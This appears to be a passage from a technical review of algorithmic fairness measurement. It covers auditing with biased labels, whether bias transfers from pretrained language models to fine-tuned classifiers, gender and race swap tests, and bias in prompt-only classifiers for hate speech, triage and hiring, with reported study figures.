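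The comparisons between original and biased data hold despite these doubts, because the added bias is the only difference. The doubts matter more for the claim that fairness and accuracy need not conflict. On the fair test sets, several methods improved both, and the gaps in pass rates and error rates shrank together. The identity implies that we should expect this when the true base rates are almost equal, but not when they differ substantially.

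Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, criticises this equal-groups assumption and artificial bias more generally. Real discrimination depends on more than group membership, and developers who invent a bias may choose one that suits their method. Lenders and Calders therefore asked people to predict the grades of pupils in the Student dataset from short descriptions. The predictions were biased against boys, so the researchers had realistic biased labels to compare with the actual grades.

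Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, trained models on these guesses. Fairer models were less accurate when tested on the guesses but more accurate when tested on the actual results. The methods with the best apparent trade-off on the guesses did worse on the actual results. The reversal therefore does not depend on artificial bias, though this evidence comes from only 856 examples, and they accept that the actual results probably contain some bias too.

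### Auditing without a fair test set

An auditor who has only biased records can still use some measures, depending on which bias is likely. If the labels are suspect but the people in the test set are representative, the gap in positive-prediction rates is still correct, though it cannot show whether it is justified.

The measured true positive rate can also stay accurate under some label bias. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) identifies equal positive-prediction rates and equal true positive rates as criteria that can remain robust when the disadvantaged group's labels are biased. If some of a group's positive labels become negative at random, the remaining positives are a random sample of the true ones, so the measured rate is right on average. This only works if the errors are random. In the example of models A and B, model A's measured true positive rate for men is 100%, but the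 actual rate is 60%. A penalty on scores causes a similar problem, because it turns borderline passes into fails and leaves the clear passes.

If the problem is probably selection bias that depends only on group and result, the true and false positive rates are more trustworthy than the gap in positive-prediction rates. An auditor can check whether people are missing from the dataset by comparing it with outside figures, such as the number of men and women who enrolled.

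Patterns in the records can also rule out some explanations. In a made-up example from Favier and colleagues, 0% of men with a bachelor's degree, 75% of those with a master's and 100% of those with a doctorate have a positive label. For women, the shares are 0%, 50% and 67%. If men and women with the same degree really have equal chances, label bias could explain the gap, because each share for women is two thirds of the share for men. Selection bias that depends only on sex and result could not explain it, because all women with a doctorate would deserve a positive label, and selection can change how many of them are in the data but not how they are labelled.

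With real data, chance variation would blur these patterns. The test also depends on the assumption about equal chances. Without it, the same figures could reflect a real difference between men and women. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) similarly notes that measurement errors and historical inequality can look almost the same in the data but call for different remedies. To distinguish biased marking from a real difference, an auditor needs information from outside the records, such as a sample of exam papers that independent examiners have marked again without knowing the students' sex.

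## Text classifiers built on pretrained language models: which training data matter

Many text classifiers learn from two sets of training data. Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge amount of general text, usually by making it predict missing words. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples, such as comments marked as toxic or harmless. With newer models, developers often skip fine-tuning and describe the task in a prompt.

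The general text used for pretraining may associate surgeons with men, and the labelled examples used to train the classifier may include few female surgeons. According to the bias transfer hypothesis, associations from pretraining carry over to the finished classifier. If that is right, fixing one pretrained model would improve every classifier built on it. For fine-tuned classifiers, however, changing the labelled examples has usually made much more difference than changing the pretrained model.

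### Word associations

Early tests of the hypothesis measured associations between words. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so researchers can check whether "nurse" is closer to "woman" than to "man". They can also ask a model to fill in blanks and calculate

association of "he" with chefs = log [P("he" in "___ is a chef") ÷ P("he" in "___ is a ___")].

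Subtracting the same quantity for "she" gives the bias score.

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant et al., 2021) found no reliable correlation between biased associations in word embeddings and bias in applications. For one application, which identified whom a pronoun refers to, the paper compared accuracy on sentences about women and about men.

*On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) suggests one reason through a thought experiment. Suppose southerners use "northern" as an insult, while northerners never use the word. If a developer removes the word's negative association, a classifier that labels comments as positive or negative becomes less accurate on southerners' complaints and no more accurate on northerners'. Removing a word's association with a group helps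 members of that group only if they use the word, and use it differently from other people.

Cabello and colleagues also tested 13 pretrained models. They compared three measures of association with two measures of how much better a model predicted the words that one sex would choose to fill a blank than the words the other would choose. They report only whether each correlation was positive or negative, and conclude that bias and fairness are uncorrelated. When the correlations are calculated from the sizes of the performance gaps in their published tables, five of the six are between −0.15 and 0.19. The sixth is 0.61, which would be significant on its own but could be due to chance among six comparisons.

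In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) studied classifiers of occupation and toxicity, altering the pretrained model and the task data separately. Reducing bias in the pretrained model did little to reduce disparities after fine-tuning, and skews in the task data predicted those disparities better than bias in the pretrained model did.

### The swap test

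A finished text classifier can have an equal-opportunity gap, as in the earlier cases. Researchers can also change only the name, gender or dialect in a text and check whether the classifier's answer changes. This swap test measures behaviour bias because it detects reliance on group membership, and it does so more directly than the tree count used for the student records.

The two measures can give conflicting results. Suppose a classifier has to recognise surgeons from their biographies, and the test set has 100 surgeons of each sex. Among the women, 60 biographies contain strong evidence of the job, 20 moderate evidence and 20 weak evidence. Among the men, the numbers are 40, 20 and 40.

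| Evidence the classifier requires | Women recognised | Men recognised | Answers changed by swapping pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for everyone | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Strong for "she", moderate for "he" | 60% | 60% | 20% |

The first classifier passes the swap test but has an equal-opportunity gap of 20 percentage points. The second has no gap, although it rejects 20 women whom it would have recognised as men and accepts 20 men whom it would have rejected as women. In general,

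equal-opportunity gap = difference between the groups' texts + effect of the swap.

The first term compares women's biographies with men's when both have female pronouns. The second compares the men's biographies with female pronouns to the same biographies with male pronouns. For the second classifier, the terms are 20 and −20 points. The first term includes the effect of proxies in the text, similar to the unlabelled objects that helped image networks amplify a skew.

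Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, found that two measures of gender bias can disagree. They used nearly 400,000 online biographies from 28 occupations. When they set the weights of all gendered words to zero in a simple word-counting model, swapping the gender of a biography had no effect for any occupation, but the model still recognised men and women at different rates in most occupations (an equal-opportunity gap). The two measures could also favour opposite genders. For physicians, one model recognised women 10.5 percentage points more often than men, yet changing a biography from male to female made recognition half a percentage point less likely.

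### Changing one set of training data at a time

Chen and colleagues also tested whether bias transfers from pretraining. They used ALBERT, an older language model, and a version of it whose pretraining included gender-swapped text. They fine-tuned both on the biographies, with and without adding gender-swapped copies. They also tried reweighting the biographies according to how often each combination of gender and occupation occurred. The figures below are root mean squares across the occupations, in percentage points.

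| Pretraining text | Biographies for fine-tuning | Equal-opportunity gap | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| Gender-swapped | Original | 8.4 | 2.8 |
| Original | Swapped copies added | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Gender-swapped | Swapped copies added | 7.6 | 0.2 |
| Original | Reweighted | 4.3 | 0.4 |

Changing the pretraining text reduced neither the effect of the swap nor the equal-opportunity gap. Adding swapped copies to the task data almost eliminated the effect of the swap, but changed the gap by less than the usual variation between runs. Reweighting reduced both. Accuracy stayed between 95.2% and 95.5% throughout.

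The fine-tuning set contained more than 255,000 biographies, which is probably enough to override many associations from pretraining. A classifier fine-tuned on only a few hundred labelled examples might keep more of those associations. The result also depends on how much the swapped pretraining text had already weakened them.

Reweighting was less successful in a second task, detecting toxic comments with BERT, another older model. With reweighting, the gap between the share of comments about women flagged as toxic and the share for comments about men fell from 2.8 to 1.4 points, but the effect of the swap on the share flagged rose from 0.9 to 1.4 points.

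Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, also measured both kinds of bias in toxicity classifiers. They fine-tuned BERT with and without swapped copies, and prompted the newer Qwen3-4B to do the same task without fine-tuning. In the table, the effect of the swap is the average change in the probability of the predicted answer, and all figures are in percentage points.

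| Classifier | Groups | Gap in missed toxic comments | Gap in false alarms | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Black, white | 10.0 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| BERT, swapped copies added | Black, white | 18.5 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompt only | Black, white | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.6 |
| BERT | Women, men | 12.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| BERT, swapped copies added | Women, men | 7.6 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompt only | Women, men | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

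For race, adding swapped copies to the training data made BERT less sensitive to the swap but almost doubled the gap in missed toxic comments. For gender, it reduced both the sensitivity and that gap, but widened the gap in false alarms. How BERT compares with Qwen also depends on the measure. For race, BERT had a smaller gap in missed toxic comments than Qwen but a larger swap effect, and the reverse was true for gender.

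### Classifiers that use only a prompt

A model that classifies from a prompt has no task-specific training set, so any bias must come from the general text it was pretrained on, from later training to follow instructions, or from the prompt itself.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current models from Chinese developers as detectors of hate speech. They used 421 sentence templates and filled each one with seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants. The correct answer was the same for every group, and they calculated

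excess error = the group's error rate − the average error rate of the other six groups.

Every group appears in the same sentences, so the groups' texts do not differ. The swap test and the error gap therefore agree.

All four models had an average accuracy above 95% across hateful and harmless sentences. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Adding a definition of hate speech that explicitly included sex to the prompt reduced these gaps to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition did not mention immigrants, and Hy4's gap for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The wording of a prompt can therefore increase bias without any change in the training data.

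Most of the differences in false alarms came from the test. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people, and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 false alarms about Black people involved slurs that members of a group use among themselves, and the test included such sentences for only some groups. On identical sentences, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points.

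Group averages can hide the effects of a gender swap on individual answers. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked five language models how urgently emergency patients needed care. They created 9,346 pairs of descriptions that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. The swap changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of the answers, depending on the model. Yet the shares of men and women placed in the two most urgent categories never differed by more than 2.4 percentage points, partly because changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

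DeepSeek-V3.1 had the strongest bias in one direction. According to its published rates, it gave the woman the less urgent score in about 8.2% of pairs and the man in 3.8%. It also tied for the smallest calibration gap, so an auditor who checked only calibration would have missed the bias. Within each urgency level, the shares of men and women who had needed hospital admission differed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

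The result of a swap test also depends on what the researchers swap. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested how 19 models labelled whether the people in short texts seemed hireable. Every model labelled people hireable more often when they had typically Black names instead of typically white ones, by 3 percentage points on average. But when Törnberg rewrote texts from standard American English into African American Vernacular English, every model labelled people hireable less often, by 31 points on average.

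Törnberg suggests that developers trained models to avoid the most visible form of hiring bias and overcorrected, while leaving bias against the dialect in place. He did not test this explanation, and he could not calculate error gaps because there were no correct answers. Still, a test that used only names would have made these models appear to favour Black applicants.

### Could the weak correlations be noise?

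Two kinds of bias may be closely linked even if their measures barely correlate, because random error weakens correlations. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2),

where reliability is the share of a measure's variation that is not random error. A true correlation of 0.6 with reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5 would appear as only 0.27. With 13 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) recommends checking reliability, for example by retraining a model from a different random starting point and measuring its bias again.

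There is good evidence that some measures are unreliable. Two of the association measures in Cabello and colleagues' study are versions of the same test, but their correlation across the 13 models is −0.13, so they can hardly both be good measures of the same bias. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) cites several studies in which small changes to the word lists strongly affected earlier measures, although its own measures were more stable.

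Error gaps can be noisy too. When Wang and colleagues ranked classifiers by their error gaps on one set of comments, the ranking predicted the error gaps on another set no better than chance. Rankings by the effect of the swap were much more consistent, and for the prompted models they matched perfectly.

But simply counting changed answers can greatly overstate bias. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) found that swapping a patient's gender changed 14.9% of a model's answers to medical questions, while paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another medical dataset, the study compared gender swaps with paraphrases that changed a similar number of words and found no significant effect of gender. That dataset had only 100 cases, and some paraphrases may have altered the meaning, so the study could have missed a small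 effect.

The emergency-care study had a similar problem. In one version, Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender from every description, which should have made the two descriptions in each pair identical. Nemotron-3-Super still gave different answers for 63.5% of pairs, up from 43.8% when those details were included. Much of its apparent sensitivity to gender was probably random. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its answer about as often as before, in 11.9% of pairs, but the changes no longer favoured men.

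The direction of the changes is therefore better evidence of bias than their number. Yang and colleagues confirmed this with biographies of professors and nurses. Changing a biography from male to female consistently lowered the log-odds that Qwen3-32B assigned to "professor", by about 0.5. The bias was real, but the model's predictions were usually so confident that the swap changed its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

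Noise is also a poor explanation for the results of the experiments on training data. Chen and colleagues' measure detected a fall in the swap effect from 2.6 to 0.2 points when they changed the task data, so it would have detected a similar fall from changing the pretraining text. Noise is a more serious problem for the early correlations, which cannot rule out a moderate link between word associations and biased classifiers.

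### Explanations as evidence of bias

Some researchers look for bias with attribution methods, which score how much each word contributed to a classifier's prediction, for instance by deleting the word and measuring how much the prediction changes. A high score for "Muslim" suggests that the classifier relied on religion.

Wang and colleagues found that the best of these methods can identify individual biased predictions. They took Qwen3-4B's predictions about comments that mentioned race and split them in half by the attribution score of the racial words. Swapping race changed the predicted probability by an average of 5.0 percentage points in the high-scoring half and 0.1 in the low-scoring half. Asking Qwen whether predictions were biased worked badly. It labelled only 86 of 4,000 as biased, and swapping race affected these less than the rest. The attribution scores were also unreliable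 for choosing the fairest of several models, and usually took more computing power than the swap test.

Explanations can also be better for one group than for another. In *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025), Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues found significant gender differences in how well explanation methods worked, across several tasks and language models. The differences remained even when the models were trained on largely unbiased data. If a method is less accurate for texts about women, an auditor could mistake a flaw in the explanations for a difference in how the classifier treats women and men.

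Hy4 missed hateful statements about women in 30 of Wang and Song's templates. In 22 of them, its explanation was that the statement expressed personal dislike or did not target a group, but when the same sentence was about another group, its explanation referred to protected status. This suggests that Hy4 applied a different standard to women, but a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer.
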